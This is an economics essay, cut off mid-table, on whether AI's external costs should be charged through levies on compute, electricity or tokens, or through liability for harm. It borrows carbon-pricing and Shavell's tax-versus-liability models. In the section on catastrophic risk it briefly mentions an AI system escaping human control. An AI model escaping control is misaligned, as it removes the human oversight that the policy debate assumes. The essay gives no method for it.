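# Should AI's External Costs Be Charged on Compute or on the Harm Done?

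## What are AI's external costs, and where could they be charged?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has external costs, which fall on people who neither make nor buy it and are left out of its price. The data centres that run AI models can raise their neighbours' electricity prices, and the power plants that supply them pollute the air. Criminals also use AI models to break into other people's computer systems. A government can charge for these costs early, with a levy on the chips, computing or electricity that AI uses, or it can wait until harm happens and make the responsible company pay.

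Whether it is better to charge for compute or for harm depends a good deal on the harm. In December 2026 households that buy their power from PECO, a utility in southern Pennsylvania, began paying more for it. A home that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month pays about $8.91 extra, according to Edwards, in *Pennsylvania's Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers*. Suppose that in the same month a criminal uses an AI model to find a hole in the software of a Philadelphia dental practice, and locks up its patient records for ransom. The practice knows that it was harmed, when, and roughly how much, and with luck the police find out which model the criminal used. The household knows far less about what caused its higher bill. PJM, the company that runs the regional grid, blames the price rise mainly on data centres, while PECO says it cannot put a figure on their share.

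A lawsuit would be hopeless for the household, because many data centres across several states together cause its loss of nine dollars a month. A charge on the electricity those data centres use would at least reach the right group of companies. That charge would do nothing for the dentists, because the attack used very little electricity. The model's owner would pay no more in charges for the attack than for a harmless request, such as planning a holiday.

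### How a corrective tax works

The case for charging goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about factory smoke in 1920. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies his reasoning to AI. If a price leaves out part of what an activity costs society, a tax can add the missing part. A corrective tax equals the external cost of one more unit of the activity, so whoever does it takes that cost into account.

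The clearest numbers are for pollution. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, matched the 2025 power use of about 2,800 American data centres to the power plants in each one's region, then put a money value on the early deaths and climate damage those plants cause. The total was roughly $25 billion on 250 terawatt-hours, or about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

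Suppose a data centre pays 13 cents for a kilowatt-hour, the average commercial price in the United States that year, and each kilowatt-hour does 10 cents of damage to other people. The full cost is 23 cents, but the operator considers only the 13. A computing job worth 18 cents per kilowatt-hour goes ahead. It earns the operator and the customer 5 cents between them and costs everyone else 10, so society ends up 5 cents worse off. With a 10-cent tax, that job is no longer profitable. A job worth 30 cents still goes ahead, as it should, because it is worth more than its full cost. The tax has this effect even if the government doesn't give the revenue to the people breathing the polluted air, though they might reasonably want it to.

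The estimate of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour is uncertain. Greenhouse gases make up four-fifths of Muller's total, at a damage value of about $190 per ton of carbon dioxide. At $50 per ton, an earlier official estimate, the total drops to $9.9 billion, or 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Muller also uses the average emissions of each region's power plants, whereas a corrective tax should be based on emissions from the plant that increases its output when a data centre uses more power. The estimate covers every kind of data centre, and Muller attributes only $3.7 billion of the damage to AI.

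### Where a charge could attach

AI reaches the public through a chain of companies. A chip maker sells processors to the operator of a data centre. A developer, which may rent or own the data centre, uses large amounts of computing there to train a model, setting the model's internal numbers from vast quantities of data. The developer or another firm then deploys the model by offering it to users, and each question a user sends requires a little more computing. Sometimes what a user does with the answer harms a third person.

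The law has to set a point of obligation, the place in this chain where somebody must pay. Places near the raw inputs are upstream, and places near the final use and its effects are downstream, terms familiar from carbon pricing. "Compute" in the table is the processing that chips do to train or run a model.

| Link in the chain | Charge | What the charge counts | Who would probably owe it |
|---|---|---|---|
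| Chips | Chip levy | Processors sold | Chip maker, importer or buyer |
| Data centre | Electricity levy | Kilowatt-hours drawn | Data-centre operator |
| Training and running the model | Compute levy | Hours or operations of computing | Developer or cloud provider |
| Use | Token tax | Text the model reads and writes | Company selling access to the model |
| Harm | Liability | Damage that a victim can prove | Developer, deployer or user |

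The charges on chips, electricity and compute are input levies, which fall on something AI uses, whatever harm follows. An electricity levy covers both training and everyday use, in rented data centres and in a developer's own. But Faivre and Cen point out that the bill goes first to the data-centre operator, who may not pass it on to the AI companies whose work caused the demand.

A token tax applies later in the chain. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies already bill by them. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing a percentage of that bill, so at 10% a company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it sells. This charges for use, not for what AI does to people. A company would owe the same tax on a thousand tokens of a recipe as on a thousand tokens of working attack code, and more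 on a long refusal of a dangerous request than on a short answer that complies. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on tokens sold also misses most of the computing used to develop a model.

Only liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, is based on the harm itself. A company pays nothing under it when its product hurts nobody, but also when the victim cannot show who caused the harm.

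### Four classes of cost

Faivre and Cen list eight kinds of harm that might count as external costs of AI. The choice between a levy and liability depends mostly on whether anyone can name the victim and the cause, and whether a company could ever pay for the harm. Sorted by these criteria, AI's external costs fall into four classes.

Resource costs come from the power, water and materials that AI consumes. They include the pollution damage Muller describes, the strain on local water supplies, and the cost of new power lines. Power and water use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it. The harm per unit is harder to measure because it varies by place, and a gallon of water taken from a dry region does more damage than a gallon from a wet one.

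Only part of the rise in household power bills is clearly an external cost. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the Texas grid in 2030 with 371 announced data-centre projects connected to it. In their main case, household power costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. Of that rise, 32% came from new transmission lines, whose cost Texas spreads over its customers. This part is an external cost because households pay for lines that the data centres needed, though Kury (2026) warns in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay* that it is hard to work out how much each data centre owes. The other 68% came from a higher wholesale price, which economists call a pecuniary externality. When a new buyer bids up the price of fish, for example, the other buyers lose, but the fishermen gain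 about as much, and the new buyer pays the higher price too. In the textbook case, this gives no reason for a tax.

In *Data Centers and Electricity Bills*, Lee and Schmalz (2026) work out when the textbook case does not hold. In their model, the utility's revenue eventually returns to households, so a household that can borrow freely to cover a high bill loses nothing. A household at its borrowing limit has to cut its other spending. As households do this, house prices fall, and the borrowing limit, which depends on those prices, tightens further. These households' losses are not matched by gains to anyone else. They could escape the losses by moving, but moving is expensive.

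Lee and Schmalz derive two possible remedies, a tax on household borrowing before the data centre arrives or an early rebate of the utility's revenue, but not a tax on the data centre's electricity. Their result also depends heavily on the assumption that the money comes back to the households that paid it. If it goes to the owners of power plants, those households are poorer whether or not they can borrow. That's a strong complaint about fairness, but it doesn't justify a corrective tax on the whole 1.64 cents.

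It isn't settled that data centres have raised electricity bills everywhere. Power companies have large fixed costs, and a big new customer can help to pay them. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), by researchers at EPRI, an electric-power research institute, compared household power prices across American states as data-centre capacity grew. It found that the growth modestly lowered average rates between 2015 and 2024, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (2026). *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average, and calls the effect on household bills theoretically ambiguous.

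The EPRI data stop just before the largest jump, however. PJM pays power plants to be available for future demand, and *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the price it pays rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). So the Pennsylvania household is probably right about the cause of its higher bill, but this doesn't settle how much of the increase a corrective tax should cover.

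The second class is traceable harms to identifiable victims, such as the dental practice or a person whose private data leaks out of a model. These victims can be compensated and, at least in principle, someone can be charged. Faivre and Cen think taxes suit some of these harms badly, however well the harms can be measured, because a tax on privacy violations or discrimination would imply that some amount of either is acceptable as long as the company pays.

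The third class is diffuse harm, and misinformation is the standard example. A model can produce plausible falsehoods for almost nothing, and readers, platforms and public institutions are left to check them. Nobody sues over ten minutes spent checking a quotation, and usually nobody could say which model was at fault. Part of the cost of hacking also belongs here, because firms that no one has attacked still pay for better defences and more expensive insurance. An attack itself can fall into this class if the police never learn which model helped, because the dentists' loss is then just as hard to charge for.

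The last class is catastrophic risk, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or an AI system escaping human control. The chance may be small, there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it, and the damage could exceed a company's total assets. Faivre and Cen argue that even if no disaster happens, the risk already imposes costs through fear and society's spending in response, but those costs are no easier to price than the disaster.

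### Taxes that aim at revenue

Many proposed AI taxes have little to do with external costs. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips and ten on AI companies and their products, among others. It begins with the complaint that the leading AI developers make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The larger worry is that AI will take over paid work and shrink the revenue from taxing it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put labour's share of American federal revenue at about three quarters. Irwin and colleagues propose their token tax mainly to make up for this loss.

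A tax meant to raise revenue and a tax meant to reduce harm can have the same rules but conflicting aims. A treasury that needs money doesn't want the tax base to shrink, but a corrective tax works when companies find ways to do less of the harmful activity, which reduces revenue.

The two aims, raising revenue and pricing pollution, also lead to different exemptions. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would tax the tokens consumers buy and exempt those businesses buy, because a tax on business inputs builds up from one stage of production to the next. That exemption is sensible for raising revenue but makes no sense for pricing pollution, since a token needs as much electricity when a business buys it as when a consumer does. Korinek and Lockwood also reject compute taxes outright, comparing them to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat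 on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.) The steel comparison leaves out pollution. If computing does harm that its price omits, a tax of the right size makes the economy more efficient.

Some proposals do start from the harm. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) gives as examples taxes on data centres' electricity, on AI's carbon emissions, and on the number of computing operations each company uses. Any of these taxes can act as a price on harm, whatever its inventors intended. How well it does so depends first on its targeting accuracy, or how closely the thing taxed rises and falls with the damage.

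Job loss is missing from the four classes because economists dispute whether it is an external cost. When a firm replaces its call-centre staff with a model, the staff lose their wages and the firm and its customers gain the savings, so the loss looks like a transfer, as with the dearer fish. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing labour is not in itself an external cost, but they think it can create external costs when it is widespread, because skills lose their value in many occupations at once, leaving workers with nowhere to go, and the government loses payroll tax just when more people need its help. They also cite the economists Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that each firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales and therefore propose a tax on automation. Lee and Schmalz's argument about bills plausibly applies too, since a worker who can neither borrow nor afford to move suffers a loss that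 nobody else's gain offsets. The sceptics' best reply is that the lost payroll tax results from the choices of governments, which could tax wages less and capital more without deciding that a machine harms anyone by doing a job. Even if job loss is an external cost, a token tax would be a poor way to charge for it, because it falls equally on a model that replaces a clerk and one that helps a clerk.

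## What does carbon pricing teach about where to charge?

Climate economists have studied this choice for carbon dioxide. A government can charge the mine or refinery, whoever burns the fuel, or someone in between. In *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, Mansur (2012) models what society gains and loses by moving the charge.

The model defines "upstream" and "downstream" relative to the place where the pollution happens. When a data centre gets its electricity from a gas plant, the pollution happens at the plant's chimney, so a levy on the data centre's electricity is downstream of it. A levy on the computing behind a cyberattack is upstream of the damage. Mansur expects a loss in both directions that grows with the distance.

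### Three ways to cut pollution

The firm in Mansur's model burns fuel to make something it sells. Its emissions are q × F × r, where q is its output, F is the carbon in the fuel it burns per unit of output, and r is the share of that carbon that escapes into the air. If the firm does nothing about pollution, r is 1. The firm can lower q by making less, lower F by switching to a cleaner fuel, or lower r by cleaning up at the end of the pipe, which for a power plant means trapping the carbon before it leaves the chimney.

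If the government charges τ dollars for each tonne emitted, the firm owes τ × q × F × r, where q × F is the carbon in its fuel and r is the share that escapes. The firm can save money by lowering q, F or r. If the government instead charges t dollars for each tonne of carbon in the fuel, the firm owes t × q × F, because the tax office assumes that all the carbon escapes. With a price on emissions, the firm cleans up until the last step costs as much as it saves, which Mansur writes as τFq = −∂a/∂r, where a is the cost of cutting pollution. With a price on fuel, lowering r doesn't reduce the tax, so the left side of that equation is zero and the firm spends nothing on cleaning up.

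Suppose a plant burns fuel that produces 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the charge is $50 a tonne, equal to the damage a tonne does. Equipment costing $30,000 a year would trap 900 of those tonnes. Under a charge on emissions, the equipment cuts the plant's bill from $50,000 to $5,000, so its owner buys it. Under a charge on fuel, the bill is $50,000 with or without the equipment, so the owner has no reason to buy it. The 900 tonnes then go into the air and do $45,000 of damage that $30,000 would have prevented.

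Mansur measures the loss for a fixed total cut in emissions. If firms earn nothing by cleaning up at the pipe, they have to find the whole cut by making less and switching fuel, and each further tonne costs more than the one before. The extra cost is the area between two curves:

AddCost = ∫ (MAC_in − MAC_end) dA, from A* to Â

Here Â is the total cut required, and A* is the part that firms would achieve by reducing output and changing fuel if every method of cutting emissions were rewarded. MAC_in is the cost of cutting one more tonne by reducing output or changing fuel, and MAC_end is the cost of cutting that tonne at the pipe. If the cheapest way to cut 100 tonnes includes cleaning up 30 of them at the pipe for $40 each, and cutting those 30 by switching fuel would cost $70 each, a charge on fuel wastes $900.

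The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which aimed to reduce acid rain, made American coal-fired power plants hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they released. Plants could trade the permits, which put a price on emissions much as a tax would. A plant could cut its emissions by burning low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, a device that strips sulphur out of the exhaust gas. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) gives results for the 263 generating units in the first phase. About 52% of the units mainly switched or blended their coal, and they supplied 59% of the reduction. About 10% installed scrubbers, and they supplied 28%. A charge on the sulphur in coal would have given plants no reason to install scrubbers, and Mansur suggests that such a charge could have been quite costly.

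It is hard to tell how costly that is. The Energy Information Administration's *The Effects of Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments* puts the 1995 cost of scrubbing at $322 per ton of sulphur dioxide removed, and the cost of switching to lower-sulphur coal at $113 to $167. The law also deliberately encouraged scrubbers to protect the producers of high-sulphur coal, so some of that 28% was there for political reasons. But those are average costs, and they don't show what it would have cost to cut more than a million further tons at plants that hadn't already found switching worthwhile. Switching was also cheap partly by luck, because Congress had deregulated the railways years earlier, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest. A government that charges only for the fuel is relying on switching to stay the cheaper method, and it gives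 nobody a reason to invent a better scrubber.

### The cost of counting emissions

So far the argument favours charging emissions directly, but it assumes that somebody can measure them for nothing. Power plants have monitors in their chimneys. Cars don't, and there are a great many cars. Mansur follows petrol along its chain in the United States:

| Link in the chain | Approximate number |
|---|---|
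| Refineries | 150 |
| Wholesale terminals | 390 |
| Petrol stations | 105,000 |
| Registered vehicles | 244 million |

Nearly all the carbon dioxide comes out at the last link. If monitoring one payer costs κ a year and link v has l_v payers, Mansur's rule is to charge at the link with the smallest total of

AddCost_v + κ × l_v

or lost abatement plus the cost per payer times the number of payers. Even if it cost only $100 a year to monitor a car, monitoring all of them would cost $24.4 billion. Monitoring 150 refineries at $100,000 each would cost $15 million. Drivers can't trap carbon at the exhaust at any sensible price, so the loss from charging refineries instead is small, and the refinery wins easily.

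The rule doesn't always favor charging upstream. More companies extract oil around the world than own refineries in the United States, so a charge on oil wells would have more payers and lose more abatement. Where there are fewer polluters than fuel suppliers, charging the polluters means fewer payers and less lost abatement. Better technology can also change the best place to charge, and Mansur acknowledges that it may one day be practical to regulate 250 million vehicles directly.

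Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, proposed collecting a US carbon tax from 146 refineries, 1,438 coal mines and either the 500 largest natural-gas producers or the plants that process the gas, plus the points where fuel enters the country. Fewer than 3,000 collection points would cover 80% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, and they judged that close to 90% was possible at modest extra cost. Tsai (2026), in *Accounting burden in carbon tax, cap and trade, CBAM*, counts roughly 1,200 refineries, coal mines and gas-processing plants, which could cover about 76% of emissions. A permit system for large factories and power plants would need at least 8,000 payers.

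The United States had 1,470 coal-fired generating units and about as many coal mines, so the number of collection points hardly matters in deciding where to charge for coal's emissions. Metcalf and Weisbach still preferred charging at the mines, partly because mines also leak methane, another greenhouse gas, and the same charge could cover it.

Their proposal relies on two principles. The first is that the amount of carbon in a fuel nearly determines how much is emitted when it burns. The second is that a tax has the same effects whoever pays it. A refinery that owes $50 a tonne adds it to the price of petrol, and drivers respond much as they would if they had paid the tax themselves. The second principle holds only if the company that owes the tax can pass it on. Metcalf and Weisbach warn that state regulators, who set many electricity prices, may not let a power company do so. The same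 problem would arise if a data-centre operator absorbed an electricity levy instead of charging its AI customers for it, as Faivre and Cen fear.

The European Union is now trying the upstream approach for heating and road fuel. Its existing trading system charges factories and power plants for what they emit. A second system will be fully operational in 2028, and it will require fuel suppliers, rather than drivers or households, to buy the permits, according to the European Commission's *About the ETS2*. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, cites a Commission estimate of about 11,400 payers. That is many more than 150, but far fewer than the number of cars and boilers in Europe.

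### Sweden's two carbon prices

Sweden offers a rare chance to compare the running costs. It has taxed the carbon in fuel since 1991, collecting the tax from companies authorised to store and sell fuel. Since 2005, many of these companies have also been in the EU's trading system, which charges them for emissions from their own plants. Coria and Jaraitė (2018), in *Transaction Costs of Upstream Versus Downstream Pricing of CO2 Emissions*, surveyed the 379 Swedish firms covered by one or both schemes and asked what it had cost them in 2012 to monitor, report and verify their fuel or emissions. Of the 130 that replied, 59 gave usable answers for both schemes.

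| Cost to firms covered by both schemes | Carbon tax | EU trading system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time, average working days a year | 33.8 | 51.4 |
| Total cost including equipment, average per firm | €16,700 | €34,100 |
| Staff and outside help, median per tonne | €0.26 | €1.31 |
| Share of total cost spent on outside help | 6% | 39% |

The trading system cost these firms about twice as much in total. The burden was heaviest for small emitters. Among all the surveyed firms in the trading system, the median small emitter spent about €7 a tonne on staff and outside help, when a permit cost less than €10 a tonne.

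Coria and Jaraitė conclude that their results support charging upstream, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. One scheme is a tax and the other a permit market, and they say they can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of charging at a different point in the supply chain. The number of payers can't explain the cost gap, because 223 companies paid the tax in 2012 and 264 were in the trading system. Much of the gap comes from paying for outside help. The trading system makes each firm pay an independent verifier every year, whereas the Swedish tax office checks companies through occasional audits. Firms that find the paperwork expensive may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

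The Swedish figures are good evidence that κ, the cost per payer, depends heavily on how a government checks the numbers. Mansur's model assumes κ is the same at every link. The new European system should be a better test, since it charges fuel suppliers but keeps the permits and the outside verifier.

### Paying firms to clean up

A government that charges upstream can try to recover the lost abatement by giving credits, called offsets, for cutting emissions further down the chain. The plant with the $30,000 equipment would pay the full charge on its fuel and then earn a credit for the carbon it trapped. Metcalf and Weisbach propose such tax credits for captured carbon and for fuel that nobody burns, such as oil made into asphalt.

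The hard part is the baseline, which is what the firm would have emitted anyway. The firm knows it and the government has to guess. Say the government puts a plant's baseline at 1,000 tonnes when the truth is 700. The plant installs equipment costing $12,000 a year and emits 600. It has really cut 100 tonnes, worth $5,000 at $50 a tonne, but it collects credits for 400 tonnes, worth $20,000. Mansur writes the condition for this kind of waste as

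t × α̂ > a > t × α

where α̂ is the cut the government thinks it sees, α is the real one, and a is what the equipment costs. The plant makes $8,000, and society spends $12,000 to prevent $5,000 of damage. In a system with tradable permits, total emissions rise as well. Other firms use the credits to emit 400 tonnes more, while the plant has cut only 100.

Guessing a firm's baseline too low does less harm. A plant that could clean up cheaply stays out because the credit is too small, which leaves everyone where they would have been without offsets. High and low guesses don't cancel out across many firms, because firms choose whether to join, and those with baselines set too high sign up while those with baselines set too low stay out. The errors therefore add cost even when the government's guesses are right on average.

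The acid rain programme may have given some credit for cuts that would have happened anyway. It let power companies volunteer generating units that the law didn't yet cover, and the Energy Information Administration studied six companies that used this option a good deal. Most of the volunteered units ended up with spare permits. Some of those permits may reflect real cuts, but a company would naturally start by volunteering the units whose emissions were already falling. A refund on an AI levy for safety work would also need a baseline, and would give companies the same reason to claim refunds for work they already planned to do.

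### Leakage and reshuffling

A charge also fails when the pollution moves somewhere it doesn't apply. In Mansur's account, leakage begins with a price. A charge makes regulated firms' goods dearer, so customers buy less, which is the point of it. But they also buy more from firms outside the rule. The added damage is

AddDmg_v = τ × F × r × [Q(p₁) − Q(p₀)]

where Q is what unregulated firms supply, p₀ is the price without the charge and p₁ the price with it, and F and r now describe the unregulated firms' fuel and chimneys. If they barely respond to a higher price, the bracket is close to zero. Other things being equal, the best place to charge is therefore the link where outsiders find it hardest to step in.

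Metcalf and Weisbach expect that if the United States taxed marine fuel, ships would avoid the tax by refueling in countries without one. Narrow rules can also let more activity escape than broad ones, because a narrowly defined product has more close substitutes.

Reshuffling is a version of leakage in which nothing physical changes. If one state makes its electricity retailers account for the carbon in the power they buy, generators can sell their hydroelectric power to that state and their coal power to its neighbours. The state's electricity becomes much cleaner on paper, though every plant runs as before. A tariff on the carbon in imports can cause the same reshuffling, since foreign factories can send their cleanest goods to the country with the tariff and sell the rest elsewhere.

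Mansur's full rule adds up all four costs. The best link is the one with the smallest total of lost abatement, monitoring costs, damage from leakage and the expected loss from offsets:

AddCost_v + κ × l_v + AddDmg_v + E[OffLoss_v]

Leakage can outweigh all the other factors, so a link in the supply chain with very few payers is still a poor place to charge if those payers can easily move somewhere without the charge.

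### Trade and the purely upstream tax

Weisbach later found that trade undermines the economic principle in his paper with Metcalf. *Trade, Leakage, and the Design of a Carbon Tax* (Weisbach, Kortum and colleagues, 2022) models a world in which one group of countries taxes carbon and the rest do nothing. When the taxing countries trade with the others, it matters whether extractors or users pay the tax, though it wouldn't if the tax covered the whole world or if countries didn't trade.

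A tax on using fuel lowers demand, which pushes down the world price, and people in untaxed countries burn more. A tax on extracting fuel lowers supply, which pushes the world price up, and untaxed countries dig up more. Both taxes leak, but they move the world price in opposite directions. By using some of each, the taxing countries can limit how much everyone else reacts. In the simplest version of the model, the best mix satisfies

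t_e / t_c = |C*′| / Q*′

where t_e is the tax on extraction and t_c the tax on consumption. C*′ and Q*′ are the amounts by which untaxed countries change their consumption and their extraction when the price rises by a dollar. The two taxes should add up to the worldwide damage from a tonne. If that damage is $60, and a dollar on the price makes untaxed countries burn two units less and extract one unit more, the tax on extraction should be $40 and the tax on consumption $20.

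In their simulations, with OECD countries as the taxing group, adding an extraction tax to a tax on domestic production nearly doubled the cut in global emissions for the same cost. That result assumes that other countries' extraction responds weakly to price (an elasticity of 0.5, meaning a 10% higher price brings 5% more extraction). With an elasticity of 2, the mix of extraction and production taxes did noticeably worse, and taxes on consumption did better. Nobody knows the true elasticity very well. The model also assumes that other countries never change their own taxes in response.

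The administrative argument for charging upstream still holds. A government could collect the whole tax from mines and wells, then refund part of it on fuel exports and charge the same partial rate on fuel imports, which would shift that part of the tax onto users at home. American carbon tax bills usually set these border adjustments at the full rate, so that none of the tax stays on extraction. Weisbach and colleagues would lower the rate. Taxing the carbon in imported goods such as steel is much harder, because customs officers cannot see how a foreign mill made its steel.

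### Why carbon is an easy case

*Comment on "Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy"* (Williams 2012), published alongside Mansur's chapter, accepts the model but argues that Mansur concludes too little from it. For pollutants in general, all four costs might be large, and theory can't determine which link is best to charge. For greenhouse gases, Williams thinks the answer is clear. Trapping carbon at the chimney was too expensive to be realistic and seemed likely to stay that way, so emissions were proportional to the fuel burned. Charging for fuel instead of emissions therefore lost nothing and cut the number of payers by several orders of magnitude.

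Williams adds a political argument for charging upstream. Legislators like to grant exemptions, and owners of old cars are often exempt from emissions rules. A charge at the refinery makes exemptions much harder to grant, because the refiner doesn't know whose car the petrol will go into.

Neither the refinery nor the tax office needs to know where a fuel will be burned, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted. A government can also look up the right rate for each fuel before anyone burns it. Metcalf and Weisbach give the carbon dioxide released per million British thermal units of energy as about 54 kilograms for natural gas, 74 for crude oil, and between 93 and 104 for coal, depending on the grade.

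Sulphur differs from carbon in two ways. A scrubber can remove sulphur before it reaches the air, so emissions depend on more than the sulphur in the coal, and the damage depends on who lives downwind. Schmalensee and Stavins cite research suggesting that permits weighted by the damage in each place would have done more good than a single national price. A flat levy on the sulphur in coal would have charged a plant the same amount whether or not it had a scrubber, and wherever it was.

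The case for a fuel tax applies to a levy on compute only if compute resembles carbon more than sulphur. An hour of computing would have to do roughly the same harm regardless of who used it and for what, or the harm would have to vary only in ways that a tax office could look up beforehand, as it can with grades of coal. Companies would also have to be unable to get the same harmful result with less computing, or with computing that the levy didn't cover.

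The case for charging on compute also requires that AI have no cheap equivalent of the scrubber. Testing a model or building safeguards into it may reduce the harm from each hour of computing, but a levy on the hours gives a company no credit for doing so. In the first phase of the acid rain programme, scrubbers on a tenth of the generating units supplied more than a quarter of the reduction in emissions. For each of AI's external costs, the choice of where to charge depends on how much of the possible reduction would come from such precautions and how much could come only from computing less.

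## When does theory favour a tax, and when liability?

Mansur's model compares places to put a charge on pollution. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares taxes with liability in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010), a short working paper that the American Economic Review published the following year. He starts from the fact that economists since Pigou have recommended taxes on harmful activities, while governments have made little use of them. Oil spills, crane accidents and car crashes mostly fall under liability instead.

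A tax has to be based on things an official can count, such as barrels shipped, but the danger usually depends on many other things too. Liability works only when victims sue, and many never do. Shavell studies this trade-off in two models, one where firms differ in how dangerous they are and one where they choose how careful to be. He assumes strict liability in both, so a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

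### Firms that differ in how dangerous they are

A firm does x units of some activity and gains b(x), which rises with x but more slowly as x grows. Each unit does y dollars of harm to other people on average, counting both the chance of an accident and its size. Firms differ in y. A tanker with a weak hull that sails past fishing grounds has a higher y than a sturdy one that stays far from the coast. Society does best when each firm expands until the benefit of one more unit equals the harm it does, or b′(x) = y. Shavell calls this level of activity x*(y).

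The tax office can count units but can't work out each firm's y, so it charges everybody the same rate t. All firms then choose the same level of activity, x*(t), and the best rate is the average harm:

t* = E(y)

Under this tax, safer firms do too little and more dangerous firms do too much.

A court doesn't need to know y, because it only has to measure harm that has already happened. If every victim sued, a firm would expect to pay y for each unit and would choose the ideal level. In practice, some victims can't tell who harmed them, and others have lost too little to bother suing. Let p be the probability of suit, the chance that a harm leads to a successful claim against the firm. The firm then expects to pay py per unit and chooses x*(py). Dangerous firms still cut back more than safe ones, but every firm chooses a level above the ideal.

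Shavell proves that liability is better than the tax if and only if p is above a threshold p* between 0 and 1. At p = 0 liability changes nothing, so the tax is better. The outcome under liability improves steadily as p rises and is ideal at p = 1, where the outcome under the tax is not, so liability overtakes the tax exactly once. He also proves that, for any p below 1, the tax is better if harm varies little enough between firms.

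### A worked example

Suppose a firm's benefit from x units of activity is b(x) = 100x − x²/2, so one more unit is worth 100 − x. Half the firms cause harm of 10 per unit and the other half 50. A firm that expects to pay c per unit expands until 100 − x = c. Activity is ideal when 100 − x equals the harm per unit, which means 90 units for the safer firms and 50 for the dangerous ones. A firm at the wrong level costs society half the square of the gap between its actual and ideal activity.

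With no policy, every firm does 100 units. The gap of 10 produces a loss of 50 and the gap of 50 produces a loss of 1,250, so the average loss is 650.

| Policy | Safer firm's activity | Dangerous firm's activity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| No policy | 100 | 100 | 650 |
| Tax of 30 | 70 | 70 | 200 |
| Liability, half of harms lead to a claim | 95 | 75 | 162.5 |
| The same liability plus a tax of 15 | 80 | 60 | 50 |

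The average loss under liability alone is 650 × (1 − p)². This equals the tax's average loss of 200 when 1 − p = √(200/650), or about 0.55, so the threshold p* is about 0.45. Liability does better than the tax when p is above p*, which can happen even when more than half of the harms never lead to a claim.

The threshold depends on how much firms differ. For a benefit function of this shape it works out as

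p* = 1 − √(Var(y) / E(y²))

where Var(y) is the variance of harm across firms. If the two kinds of firm caused harm of 25 and 35 instead of 10 and 50, the threshold would rise to about 0.84, and a tax would usually be the better choice. Now suppose that nine firms in ten cause harm of 2 and the tenth causes 82. The threshold falls to 0.08. The best tax is 10, and it barely helps, cutting the average loss only from 338 to 288, because it is far too low for the one firm that matters and too high for the rest. Misuse of AI probably looks more like this last case, since most requests to a model harm nobody.

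### Using both

A government can also combine a tax with liability. If λ is the share of the harm that a court makes a losing defendant pay, a firm expects to pay t + λpy per unit. Shavell proves that the best λ is 1, which means full damages, and that the best tax is above zero. He also proves that the best tax is below E(y), the right rate without liability, if the benefit function meets a technical condition (decreasing absolute risk aversion). The function in the worked example doesn't meet this condition, but the best tax is still 15, half the rate without liability.

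Full damages are best because only liability charges dangerous firms more than safe ones. Suppose a court awards less than the full harm. If it raises the award a little, and the government cuts the tax so that a firm already paying exactly the harm it does still pays the same, every safer firm pays less and every more dangerous firm pays more. Both then pay closer to the harm they do. In the worked example, if courts awarded half damages and the government raised the tax to 22.5 to compensate, the loss would rise from 50 to 112.5. So a court shouldn't reduce an award because the defendant has already paid a tax. The government should adjust the tax instead, setting it in the example at 30 × (1 − p), which falls to zero if every victim sues.

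Courts could instead make up for missing claims by raising awards. If half of all harms lead to a claim, double damages would make a firm's expected payment equal the full harm. Shavell sets this option aside because the larger award may exceed what the firm owns.

### Firms that can be more careful

In the second model all firms are alike, and each chooses how much to spend on precautions, e, for every unit of activity. A tanker company, for example, can train its crew, hire a pilot boat or install sonar. Harm per unit, y(e), falls as e rises, but each extra dollar prevents less harm than the one before. Harm and precautions together cost society y(e) + e per unit. This total is lowest when y′(e) = −1, where the last dollar spent on precautions prevents one dollar of harm.

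Shavell assumes that the tax can't depend on a firm's level of care, e, because precautions are costly to check or because firms choose them after paying the tax. Being careful then doesn't lower a firm's tax, so the firm spends nothing on care, just as a charge on fuel gave power plants no reason to install scrubbers. The best tax is y(0), the harm done by a careless firm. It leads to the right amount of activity given that firms take no care, but every firm is more dangerous than it should be.

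Under liability the firm minimises py(e) + e, so it spends up to the point where py′(e) = −1. It takes some precautions but too few, and it does too much of the activity. As in the first model, liability wins if p is above some threshold below 1. When the government uses both, damages should again be full, and the tax should equal the part of the harm that escapes suit:

t** = (1 − p) × y(e_J)

where e_J is the level of precaution that firms choose under the combined policy.

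Suppose the benefit function is the same as before, harm per unit is 36/(1 + e), and only a quarter of harms lead to a claim. A firm that takes no care (e = 0) then does harm of 36 per unit.

| Policy | Precaution per unit | Harm per unit | Activity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
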